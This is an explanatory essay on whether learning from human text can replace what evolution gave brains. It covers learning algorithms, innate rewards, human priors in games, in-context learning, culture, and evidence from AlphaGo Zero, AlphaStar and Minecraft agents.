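Nobody knows what the algorithm is. Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind and now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, offered a guess in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. A language model predicts only the next token, but each area of cortex might predict any part of its input from any other part, such as a sound from a sight, or a reflex from the thoughts that precede it. Marblestone said the brain might use a crude version of the standard training method for neural networks or something quite different.

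Text is a poor substitute for a learning algorithm because it records what people learned, and its writers don't know how their brains did the learning. A model trained on text starts with gradient descent, the rule researchers chose for adjusting its weights, so researchers have to supply whatever that rule lacks. The main exception would be a model that acquires a better way to learn while being trained to predict text, and in-context learning is some evidence that this can happen.

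Patel argued to Karpathy that evolution passed on a learning algorithm through the genome. Karpathy agreed that DNA achieves a "miraculous compression" and that it includes learning algorithms, but said that AI developers are trying to build something useful and do not need to build an animal. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that evolution also provides a lot of knowledge, or the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. The deer mice are evidence for this, since a burrow plan is knowledge that no learning algorithm could produce without instruction or practice. But human-level AI can probably do without specialised instincts like burrowing.

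### Rewards that steer learning

Marblestone suspects that researchers have neglected loss functions, the formulas that score a learner's output and so determine what it learns. Pretraining uses a single simple one. Evolution may have produced many, which apply to different parts of the brain and switch on at different ages. Together they would form a curriculum based on what had helped or harmed earlier animals.

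It is hard to explain how a genome could encode a reward for anything abstract. In Patel's interview, Marblestone imagined feeling ashamed of misdescribing a well-known AI researcher's theory on a podcast. Evolution could have favoured people who care about their standing in the tribe, but podcasts did not exist then, and no gene can refer to them.

Byrnes proposes dividing the brain into a Steering Subsystem, which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus and has inborn responses, and a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex. The Steering Subsystem has crude senses of its own. In Marblestone's example of a spider, this subsystem triggers a flinch and a negative reward when something small, dark and fast moves towards the body.

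Part of the learning system, perhaps in the amygdala, then learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. Its inputs come from everything the cortex has learned, including language. After enough experience, the sentence "there's a spider on your back" activates the same prediction as a real spider, although the genome contains nothing about sentences. Shame could work the same way, starting from simple inborn signs that another person is friendly or important.

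This takes up very little of the genome, which only has to specify some crude detectors, their responses and a learner that predicts them. The theory also explains how people raised in different cultures can share motives but attach them to different things. Marblestone acknowledged that it is speculative and that it is hard to say what experiment should come next.

The best evidence that a simple reward can make a large difference comes from machines. A reply to Byrnes on the forum LessWrong gives the example of Agent57, a program that received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. This kind of reward can be written in a few lines of code. Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on every game in a set of 57 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where the ordinary rewards are so rare that earlier programs learned almost nothing. According to the same reply, though, Byrnes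 attributes most of the gap between brains and language models to a kind of reinforcement learning that language models lack, which plans with a learned model of the world, and attributes less of the gap to rewards.

Text is full of statements about what people fear, enjoy and admire, so a model can learn to predict that someone will flinch at a spider. During pretraining, however, the model gets the same kind of score for predicting that sentence as for predicting a stock ticker. Human rewards helped determine what people noticed and wrote down, so they affect the model indirectly through its training data. If such rewards also matter for learning something that nobody has written about, developers will have to add them separately.

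### What people bring to a new game

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used a purpose-built video game to show how much people rely on what they already know. In the game, a figure must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. Redrawn versions hid familiar cues but kept the same layout and shortest solution. Each version had 120 players, recruited online, who knew the arrow keys were the controls but were not told the goal.

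| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Gravity sideways, or arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks in place of pictures | 4.3 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 |
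| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All of the visual cues about objects hidden | about 20 |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and moved around almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The true average time is probably higher than 20 minutes, because the people who quit would mostly have been slow.

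To check that the redrawn games weren't simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave smaller versions to a reinforcement learning program. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could bear weight made no significant difference, but the program took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image. By choosing this design, people had built in the prior that similar patterns mean similar things.

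One commenter on the reply to Byrnes concludes that the human learning algorithm may be nothing special, since people stop looking impressive once they lose their priors. The numbers only partly support this. Players made about 3,000 inputs a minute in a simpler game, and at that rate 20 minutes in the worst version is about 60,000 inputs. The program needed about 4 million to finish the simpler game with every cue visible. People therefore kept a large advantage even in the worst version, but they also kept their knowledge of falling, of left and right, and of games in general. The experiment can't show how much of the remaining advantage came from those priors and how much from a better algorithm.

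The study also leaves open where the players' priors came from. All the players were old enough to work online and had spent years around ladders and doors. They must have learned that keys open doors. The idea that the world consists of separate objects is more likely to be inherited, since Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that infants have a primitive version of it at two months. Babies begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and they recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at around 18 to 24 months. Broadly, the earlier a kind of knowledge appears in infancy, the more the players slowed down when they couldn't use it.

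An ability that appears early may still be learned, since a two-month-old baby has already seen a great deal, and one that appears late may be inherited, as adult teeth are. To tell learned abilities from inherited ones, researchers need cases like the foster-raised mice or the monkeys kept from seeing faces, but nobody can ethically raise a child without objects. The distinction matters less than it seems for whether learning from text can replace evolution's computation, because text contains a lot of information about keys, doors and ladders, however people came to know about them. Text is most likely to omit the priors that are too obvious for anyone to write down.

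Strong priors can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, went straight to the princess and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

### A short result can be expensive to find

Evolution may have needed a great deal of computation to find the genome even though the genome is small, so its size does not imply that researchers could soon repeat the search. A secret key of 100 bits fits in 13 bytes, but someone who learns nothing from a wrong guess may need 10^30 guesses to find it. Natural selection is more efficient than such guessing because it can keep partial successes, such as a slightly improved eye, and build on them. How much this helps depends on how often small changes lead to improvements, which cannot be inferred from the length of the genome.

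The digit experiment shows the same thing on a small scale. Ordinary training took about 20 passes through the images. To find a genome compressed 322-fold, Shuvaev and colleagues ran 500 rounds, each using a sixth of the images. That is about 83 passes, more than four times as many as ordinary training, and they also had to fit the small network in every round.

The experiment also relied on methods that evolution lacked. It used gradient descent, which calculates how each number should change, and it fed the improvements from each round of training back into the genome. Animals can't pass on what they learn through their genomes, so natural selection had to work from differences in survival and reproduction. The experiment shows that compact genomes for these tasks exist, but it provides little evidence about how much computation natural selection would need to find them.

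The point also applies to rewards and learning algorithms. According to the reply to Byrnes, human drives came from hundreds of millions of years of selection. Researchers have already rediscovered curiosity, but the drives that help people live together may take much more searching to find, even if each has a short description.

A short description can take an enormous amount of computation to carry out. Zador's example is the one-sentence instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. If the genome is more like that instruction than like the plan for a grid, someone who had the algorithm would still need to run a childhood's worth of learning. Large training runs already use more computation than the lifetime anchor, so the greater uncertainty is how much search it would take to find the algorithm.

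## What a language model takes from human text

For most of the history of animals, parents passed on almost nothing to their young except the genome, so what an animal learned was lost when it died. People pass on some of what they learn through culture, and writing stores part of that culture in a form that machines can read. The main argument for learning from text is that a model can start from this knowledge instead of repeating the work that produced it.

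### Learning that outlives the learner

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) describes how much learning is lost in species without culture. The animals of one generation together perform many billions of steps of learning. When they die, all that remains is a slight change in which genes are common. In a species with culture, the next generation also receives a fraction of what the previous one learned.

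Pope roughly estimates how much faster culture advances than the genome. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years (about 6 × 10^8 seconds), one person makes 1.2 × 10^9 updates in the time natural selection makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn outlives them, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast.

The inputs are guesses, and the calculation treats every update as equally informative. Pope thinks a brain update probably achieves more than a round of selection, which would make culture's advantage larger. But a round of selection acts on thousands of genes across a whole population, while most of what a person learns has also been learned by their neighbours. The factor could easily be wrong by a few powers of ten, but history supports the general claim. Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, says people seem to have had modern brains 60,000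 years ago and took up farming only 10,000 years ago. If so, culture has to explain most of what has changed in the past 60,000 years.

In the Sutton interview, Patel takes his example of such knowledge from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To survive by hunting seals in the Arctic, people have to make bait, find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat without poisoning themselves. Nobody could work out the whole procedure alone, so young hunters copy their elders and perhaps adjust a step or two. Animals mostly can't pass on lessons like this. Andrew Trask, another AI researcher, points out that cars keep killing animals because one that has learned about the danger struggles to warn the others.

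All this human learning accounts for very little of the computation behind the evolution anchor. At Cotra's rate for a human brain, the people who lived before farming performed about 10^35 FLOP. Roughly 10^11 people have lived since, and at 10^24 FLOP each they add about another 10^35. The total is a few millionths of the anchor's 10^41 FLOP. If text supplied only the results of human thinking, it would replace only those few millionths. A developer would still need a substitute for the rest, which went into producing brains that could think and take part in culture. Text can replace more than that only if a model also learns from it some of the abilities people needed to write it.

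Humans inherit the ability to absorb culture. A dog can grow up in the same house as a child and hear the same conversations, but only the child learns to talk. The difference must come from the genome. Transformers learn language without that inheritance, so researchers have found at least one substitute for it, though it needs far more words than a child hears.

### Pope and Mowshowitz on what the human case shows

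Pope was arguing against the forecast of a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become far more general and the methods that had kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. People who expect it often point to humans, whose abilities grew rapidly after a long period of slow biological change. Pope replies that the human case had a special cause. Billions of times more effort went into learning within lifetimes than into changing genomes, and nearly all of that learning was lost. Once culture began to preserve some of it, progress was bound to speed up.

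Pope argues that AI developers don't have this waste to remove, because they put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computation as the final run. Developers train each new model from scratch, but each run is so much larger than the last that reusing the earlier computation would save relatively little.

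Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objects that the sudden rise of human abilities must be some evidence about AI progress. If those abilities had grown gradually over millions of years, he argues, people would expect smoother progress from AI. He also sees a close parallel between AI systems that help train better AI systems and people who work out how to teach their children.

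Pope answered in terms of probability. Let J be the sudden human rise and G a general tendency of learning systems to make such leaps. J is evidence for G only if

P(J | G) / P(J | not G)

is greater than 1. Pope thinks evolution's waste, followed by culture, made the rise nearly certain with or without G, so the ratio is about 1. Mowshowitz accepted that there would be no reason to cite evolution if the outcome was that certain. He was not convinced that it was, because he could imagine the rise coming later or more slowly.

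Pope's estimate of P(J | not G) does look too high. Every species with a brain loses what its members learn, and only ours built a culture that made up for most of the loss. Something about human brains or circumstances must have made this possible, and Pope does not explain what. The missing explanation matters more for this report's question than the sharp left turn does, because whatever made human culture possible is part of what text would have to replace.

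In the same reply, Pope conceded that human brains, unlike evolution, are a useful guide to AI. Brains need less data than GPT-4, so he inferred that some designs can learn from far less. He therefore accepted that the genome supplies something useful that training on text had not.

Karpathy had a different reservation. When Patel suggested that AI training gets cultural accumulation without extra effort, Karpathy answered "yes and no", because language models in October 2025 had inherited human culture but had none of their own. No model was writing books for other models to learn from. The closest thing to such a culture may be the notes files he mentions in a post from the same month, where a model can save text to read in later sessions.

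### What a predictor has to work out

A model can improve its predictions by memorising facts, but it cannot memorise everything it has to predict. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and most of their products appear nowhere on the internet. Suppose a page contains "3817 × 2946 =" followed by the answer. A model that expects digits but cannot multiply gives each of the answer's eight digits a probability of about one in ten. Each digit then adds log 0.1, or about −2.3, to the sum of log probabilities that pretraining increases, for a total of about −18. For a model that can multiply, the total is close to zero. Training therefore pushes the model towards learning to multiply, although nobody set that as a task.

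Proofs are a similar but less clear-cut case. Word frequencies are enough to predict that "therefore" will appear somewhere in a proof, but a model predicts the next line better if it represents what the proof has established so far and what the writer is working toward.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, gives an extreme example of how predicting text can be harder than writing it. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models.) He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its primes. The writer can easily produce the page by picking the primes first and multiplying them. To predict the primes, a model has to factor each product, which nobody can do quickly when the primes are large enough. Similarly, a scientist writes up a result after seeing it, while a model has to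 predict the result from the description of the experiment.

He concludes that predicting a person's writing can take more intelligence than producing it. An actress who can predict your mistakes is not necessarily as prone to mistakes as you are.

Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had claimed too much. The lowest error that any predictor could achieve is weak evidence of how close a particular network will get, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT won't factor large numbers. One commenter gave a version of the argument that is easier to defend, that the training objective keeps rewarding better predictions after a model reaches human level. This is a reply to people who think a model cannot outdo its data even in principle, but it takes experiments to find out how far real imitators get.

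There are practical obstacles to learning the reasoning behind a text. People work on some texts for hours or days, but the model has to predict each token in one pass through its layers. If it can't reproduce the writer's reasoning in one pass, it can still improve its predictions by learning simpler patterns, such as the phrases that mathematicians tend to use at that point in a proof. Most tokens in most documents are predictable from grammar and topic, so a model can score well overall while missing the few that required hard thought.

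Yudkowsky also doubts that a network trained this way would think as people do, since its task is different from theirs. If he is right, the network can get the results of human reasoning from text, but gradient descent has to find another way to produce them. A calculator, for example, does arithmetic by a different method than people use. Learning itself is a harder case, and nobody knows how people do it.

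### Learning from the prompt

A novel contains characters whose names appear nowhere else, and a model that learns these names in the first chapter predicts the later chapters better. Pretraining on many such documents therefore rewards learning within a document, which produces in-context learning. A model shown a few invented words and their meanings can use them correctly in its next sentence.

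The simplest known mechanism is the induction head, a part of the network that searches the earlier text for the current word and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a text has mentioned Tamsin Okafor once, the head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Tamsin". Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how these heads form in transformers with two layers. For a simplified task and a modified network, they proved that training moves the parameters within only 19 dimensions. In their experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the head's appearance, and the time the head took to form grew with the square of the context length.

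These results come from tiny models, but they suggest that a network can develop a simple learning procedure without any examples of human reasoning, as long as its training data contains repetition it can exploit. If so, a model trained on text acquires a learning algorithm more because the text contains such repetition than because the model copies the algorithm of the people who wrote it.

Large models do more than copy earlier words. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) reviews earlier work by Yin and Steinhardt, who found that learning from a few examples in the prompt, called in-context learning, depends mainly on other components. These are called function vector heads, and their position in the network varies with the task. Other researchers combined the outputs of such heads into a compact representation of a task. When they inserted it into the network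 while it read a prompt with no examples, the model could still carry out the task. In-context learning therefore looks partly like learning and partly like selecting a skill that pretraining had already built. If it is mostly selection, it will help much less with tasks unlike anything in the training data.

A more mathematical line of work shows that, for one block of a transformer, reading a prompt has the same effect as a small change to the weights. The main step is short. Let W be the weights that the block applies to its input, x the input without the prompt, and x + d the input with it. Now change the weights by

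ΔW = W d xᵀ / (x · x)

Multiplying out gives (W + ΔW)x = W(x + d), so the new weights produce the same output without the prompt as the old weights did with it. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the designs of current models such as Gemma and Llama. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to every position in the text and to later blocks, and confirms it on simple regression problems.

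The algebra works for any d, whether the prompt helped or confused the model, so it does not show that the implied change is a good one. The change also depends on x, which differs from token to token, whereas someone who learns a trade ends up with one altered brain that handles every later case. Karpathy recalled experiments in which small networks trained on points along a line seemed to do something like gradient descent internally, but he said that nobody really knows how in-context learning works.

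Patel suggested that in-context learning feels more intelligent than pretraining because the model stores more of what it reads. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 can store about 0.07 bits per token of training text, while its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes per token of prompt, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy agreed, comparing the weights to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago and the prompt to having the book open. But storage is a poor measure of learning, because most of what is stored isn't new information. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most 17 bits of new information, and nearly all of the 320 kilobytes must be workspace or repetition.

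### Karpathy's "crappy evolution"

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, treats pretraining as an answer to the cold start problem, which is that a network with random parameters rarely receives a reward to learn from. His early web agent had this problem. "We are not going to re-run evolution," he writes, but there are vast numbers of internet documents, and predicting them constrains the parameters enough that later training doesn't have to start from nothing. He therefore calls pretraining "our crappy evolution".

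He told Patel that pretraining both fills the network with knowledge and builds the circuits that carry out in-context learning and problem-solving. He would like to keep the circuits, which he calls the cognitive core, and remove much of the knowledge, because he thinks models rely on memory when they should be reasoning. While he was writing a small chatbot program in 2025, coding assistants kept trying to put back a standard component that he had replaced with his own.

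Mowshowitz doubts that reasoning ability can be separated from knowledge. He says that someone with his abilities who knew far less would effectively be "kind of dumb". The coding example doesn't settle whether he or Karpathy is right, since a model that relies too much on familiar patterns may need better judgement about when to use its knowledge, rather than less knowledge. If Karpathy is right, text contains a general reasoning ability mixed with a lot of removable detail, but if Mowshowitz is right, much of what looks like inherited ability is knowledge and will be limited where the written record is sparse.

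In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that general methods which improve with more computation eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. AI developers often cite the essay in defence of large language models. Karpathy concedes that these models fit its argument badly, because people wrote the finite supply of pretraining text, curated the data for later training and tuned the mixture of reinforcement learning tasks. He also agrees with Sutton that nobody has a single clean algorithm that could simply learn from experience in the world, and that finding one would be a huge breakthrough.

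He is not sure that one exists. AlphaZero learned Go without human games, but he considers Go a closed and simple world. Animals don't prove it either, because evolution has already shaped them at birth. He calls language models ghosts, meaning imperfect statistical copies of what people have written. He thinks further training might make them more like animals, or they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds. He still thinks that animals are a useful source of ideas and that the bitter lesson is right as an ideal, though he says his uncertainty about both claims is a double-digit percentage.

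### Sutton's objection

Sutton denies that predicting text gives a useful start. In his interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. In pretraining, a model learns only which word somebody wrote, while a child who pushes a cup off a table sees what happens next.

Sutton also thinks a system without a goal isn't intelligent, since intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that next-token prediction was a goal. Sutton replied that it isn't one, because the tokens arrive whatever the model predicts and its predictions don't change the world. In his view, there is no right thing to say without a goal, and since a prior is supposed to be an early guess at the truth, a model trained on text has nothing for its prior to be a guess about.

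Another complaint is that models do not learn from consequences once they are in use, since a user's unexpected reply does not change the weights. Sutton considers this fatal because the world is too big for anyone to teach a model all of it in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues whom no training text covers. Patel answered that models do adapt within a conversation, for instance by abandoning a method halfway through a maths problem, but Sutton did not accept that this showed real surprise at what the world had done.

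Sutton's last argument is about animals. Infants wave their hands, move their eyes and babble, and nobody gives them examples of which muscles to use. He says psychologists have found basic processes for prediction and for trial and error in animals, but none for imitation. Only people go to school, and not until after infancy, while squirrels get by without it. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to human intelligence, with language as "a small veneer" on top.

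Karpathy accepts part of this. He writes that animals watch others, but that nobody operates their bodies for them while they learn, and that even holding a child's hand around a spoon may only give the child something to observe. Many young songbirds, for example, learn their song by listening to an adult, but must learn by practice how to produce the notes. Pretraining, by contrast, supplies the correct action at every step. That is an unnatural way to learn, but language models did learn to write by it.

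The veneer is thin if measured by computation, since human thought makes up only a few millionths of evolution's total. But the amount of computation evolution used to produce an ability is a poor guide to how hard that ability is to engineer. Patel remarked that AI systems can do mathematics that almost no animal can, but lack the continual learning that all mammals seem to have. Sutton agreed with Henrich's account of seal hunting and still called it a small addition to trial and error. That addition is much of the goal for someone trying to build a system that can do human intellectual work.

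The argument about goals is weaker than the one about consequences, because a prior can be useful before anyone gives it a goal. Developers of web agents, for instance, start from a language model and add the goal afterwards. Patel made this point with competition mathematics, where models trained with a clear goal had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

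Text does contain some of those consequences. Laboratory reports, repair guides and court records all describe what people did and what happened next, so learning to predict them is partly learning to predict the world. But unlike the child with the cup, the model cannot choose an experiment to settle its own uncertainty.

### The price of starting from scratch

In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask accepts what Sutton says about babies and animals but objects to the amount of computation needed to act on it. Discarding the knowledge built up through nature and culture would mean generating a comparable set of experiences again, which he estimates could take more than 10^50 operations, against about 10^26 for a current model. He compares this to asking physicists to rediscover calculus before they start work.

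Trask's larger number is loose. He allows for 10^30 living organisms, nearly all of which would have to be microbes without neurons, and his total is a billion times Cotra's. Using her 10^41 still leaves a gap of a factor of 10^15. More seriously, Sutton wants researchers to design an algorithm that learns from experience within a single lifetime, not to rerun evolution. If they find such an algorithm, it might need no more computation than a large training run. Trask's figure is the computation needed to find it by blind search, and nobody knows how much less a search by people would need.

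Sutton would avoid evolution's waste by having developers copy what one digital agent learns into each new agent, whereas every child has to learn about the world again. He expects this to save more than learning from people would. Copying would prevent the loss at death that Pope describes without using text, but the first agent would still have to get past the cold start. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton and Javed, his former student, have cofounded Oak Lab to build such agents and that they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

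### What the record leaves out

If evolution mainly supplied starting weights, the largest part of its contribution that text lacks is motor skill, such as a zebra foal's ability to run. This gap is serious for a robot but seems to matter less for intellectual work, because models learned to write, program and prove theorems without motor skill.

Unrecorded thought matters most if evolution mainly supplied a learning algorithm. A written proof leaves out the thinking behind it and how the experience changed the way the mathematician tackled her next problem. In-context learning partly makes up for this, because it is a way of learning that nobody had to describe. But it works only within a prompt, whereas a person's learning carries over to what they do afterwards. A model can save notes for later use, but these, like the proof, contain only what a person or model managed to put into words.

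Trask thinks far more knowledge is available than models have seen. He compares training sets of 100 to 200 terabytes with 180 zettabytes of digitised data, about a billion times as much. Much of that data must be video, duplicates and machine logs, so the ratio overstates how much there is to learn. Still, hospital and company records describe cases that public writing leaves out, including treatments and products that failed.

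Public text probably contains few failed attempts, because people have more reason to publish what worked. A seal hunter's instructions preserve the safe way to prepare the meat, while most of the mistakes that led to it were never recorded. The genome has the same bias, since mutations that killed their carriers early were not passed on. But if evolution also supplied rewards, animals inherited a way to recognise their own new failures, through pain, hunger or shame. Text gives a model no such signal for a mistake that nobody has described, so developers have to supply one, such as a test that the model's attempts can pass or fail.

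## How far imitation goes, measured in games

The rules of a game decide who has won, so researchers can train one program on records of human play and another on practice alone, and see which plays better. Nobody has made the same comparison for language, because no capable language model has learned without human text. In games, the value of human data has ranged from almost nothing to nearly everything, depending on the game and on whether the program could practise.

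### Go without human games

The first version of AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. DeepMind had trained one of its networks to predict experts' moves from millions of examples, a method called behavioural cloning, and had then improved it by reinforcement learning. A second network learned to estimate who was winning by training on games the program had played against itself (self-play). During a match, the program used both networks to search through likely continuations. A similar version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

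In 2017 DeepMind dropped the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only from self-play. It has a single network, which takes a board position and outputs a probability p(a) for each move a, along with an estimate v of who will win. Before each move the program explores 1,600 continuations, using the network to choose which to follow and to judge where they lead. This search produces a second set of probabilities, q(a), which usually favours stronger moves than p(a) does. The game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training then adjusts the network to reduce

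(z − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term improves the estimate of who will win. The second has the form of behavioural cloning, with the search in place of a human expert. AlphaGo Zero was therefore still an imitator, but it copied its own search, which got stronger whenever the network did.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to nil, running on 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48.

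Silver and colleagues also trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's on human games from the KGS collection. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in a test set, and at first it played better than AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours but remained worse at predicting human moves.

This comparison doesn't fully separate the quality of human moves from their quantity. If a game lasts about 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games contained roughly a billion positions, far more than the human collection. More human games might have made the imitator stronger. But people can't produce a billion expert moves in three days, so the experiment measures the value of the human records that existed.

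A second run of AlphaGo Zero lasted 40 days, with 29 million games and a network twice as deep. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. The closest rival, AlphaGo Master, was rated 4,858. It used the same learning method but started from human games and received hand-designed features of the position. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Starting from human games evidently gave no lasting advantage, though because Master also had the designed features, the match did not test the effect of the human games alone.

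Without any search, the 40-day network had a rating of 3,055. Search added more than 2,000 points, which explains how a program could learn so much by copying it.

By a rough calculation, the three-day run used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. At 200 moves a game and 1,600 continuations a move, it evaluated about 1.6 × 10^12 positions, and a network of that size needs something like 2 × 10^10 FLOP for each. The same method gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for the 40-day run, still less than the 10^24 that Cotra estimates a human brain uses while growing up. Superhuman Go therefore required no human games and far less computation than evolution used.

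AlphaGo Zero also learned in an unusual order. Beginners soon learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but the program learned to handle them only late in training. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later shifted toward ones that people had not known.

### What Go made easy

Go has short, exact rules, so a computer can work out the result of any move perfectly with very little computation. AlphaGo Zero made each move in about 0.4 seconds, and many games could run at once. A program can also score every finished game, so nobody has to judge whether the play was good.

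Self-play also avoids the cold-start problem that caused Karpathy's early web agent to fail. When two players that move at random play each other, one wins, so the program can learn from the first game. As the program improves, its opponent improves equally, so wins and losses stay balanced without anyone designing a series of lessons.

Silver and colleagues report that they gave AlphaGo Zero the rules and legal moves, chose a network structure suited to a square grid, and used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important in training it. The network design came from research on image recognition, and an automatic procedure tuned the search settings. In the terms used for evolution, AlphaGo Zero's inner loop started from random parameters, but human researchers had already done much of the outer loop.

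DeepMind soon extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) calls the new program, AlphaZero, "fully generic" because it needed no knowledge of these games beyond their rules. But both are also board games in which players can see everything and a computer can try out moves with little computation.

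### StarCraft II and the failure to start from nothing

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. A player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, compared with at most 361 points to choose from in Go, and takes thousands of actions in a game of around ten minutes.

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, first learned to predict the actions of human players in 971,000 recorded games. DeepMind (2019) reported that an early agent trained only by imitation won 95% of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about the level of a human in the gold league. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that a later agent trained only by imitation played against people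 on the official game server and ranked above 84% of them.

AlphaStar then practised for 44 days against a growing collection of opponents, mostly earlier versions of itself and agents specialised in finding its weaknesses. The final version ranked above 99.8% of human players. By one forum author's calculation, this took 13,300 years of self-play. At ten minutes a game, that is about 700 million games, while the human recordings total about 18 years.

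Vinyals and colleagues measured what the human data contributed by removing it and adding it back in stages. They used a simplified setup with one map, one pairing of armies and a limit of 10^10 steps of experience. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings, on a scale where a bot that never acts is rated zero.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
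| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "Elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies drawn from human games | 1,540 |

The agent without human data did worse than the easiest opponent in the game. Under the usual Elo formula, a rating of 149 means scoring about 70% against a player that does nothing.

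Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has learned to fight with ground soldiers. Aircraft might work better, but the agent must first construct the right buildings in the right order and then learn to fly them. An agent that tries this at random uses up its resources and loses, so reinforcement learning discourages the first steps towards a better strategy. In Go, by contrast, a slightly better player generally wins slightly more often, so a program can improve gradually.

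The table also shows that human data was useful during practice as well as before it. Practice that started from the imitator added only 84 points to imitation. Penalising the agent throughout practice for departing from the imitator's choices added another 380. The last 140 came from giving it strategies from human games, such as the order in which to construct buildings, and rewarding it for following them. These additions kept the agent trying many kinds of strategy when practice alone would have narrowed it to a few.

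StarCraft strategies can also beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against its current self may learn to beat its latest strategy but forget how to beat an older one. In the simplified setup, plain self-play reached a respectable rating of 1,519, but its win rate against its hardest past version, averaged over training, was only 46%. Adding games against difficult older opponents raised this to 71%.

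It may still be possible to learn StarCraft without demonstrations. The limit of 10^10 steps was arbitrary, and a better way of exploring might have succeeded. The first people to play StarCraft had nobody to copy, but they already knew what soldiers, aircraft and supplies were for. Players of Dubey and colleagues' game relied on similar knowledge, and they finished quickly only when the game had familiar pictures. AlphaStar had to get the equivalent knowledge from recordings.

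### Minecraft with and without practice

Minecraft allows a closer look at how human data and practice can replace each other. Players explore a large world of blocks, and researchers often use finding a diamond as a test. The player has to make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron and an iron one to mine diamonds. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and every attempt is in a new random world.

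VPT (Video PreTraining) began with imitation. Its developers paid contractors to play 2,500 hours of Minecraft while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used the recordings to train a network to infer a player's actions from video, ran it on 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web, and trained an agent to copy the inferred actions. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) reports that about $2,000 worth of contractor play was enough to make the web videos usable for this training.

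With imitation alone, VPT occasionally made a wooden pickaxe. It found diamonds only after another 194,000 hours of reinforcement learning in the live game. VPT's developers expected imitation to help mainly by guiding exploration, because an agent that already acts roughly like a person is far more likely to come across something worth learning.

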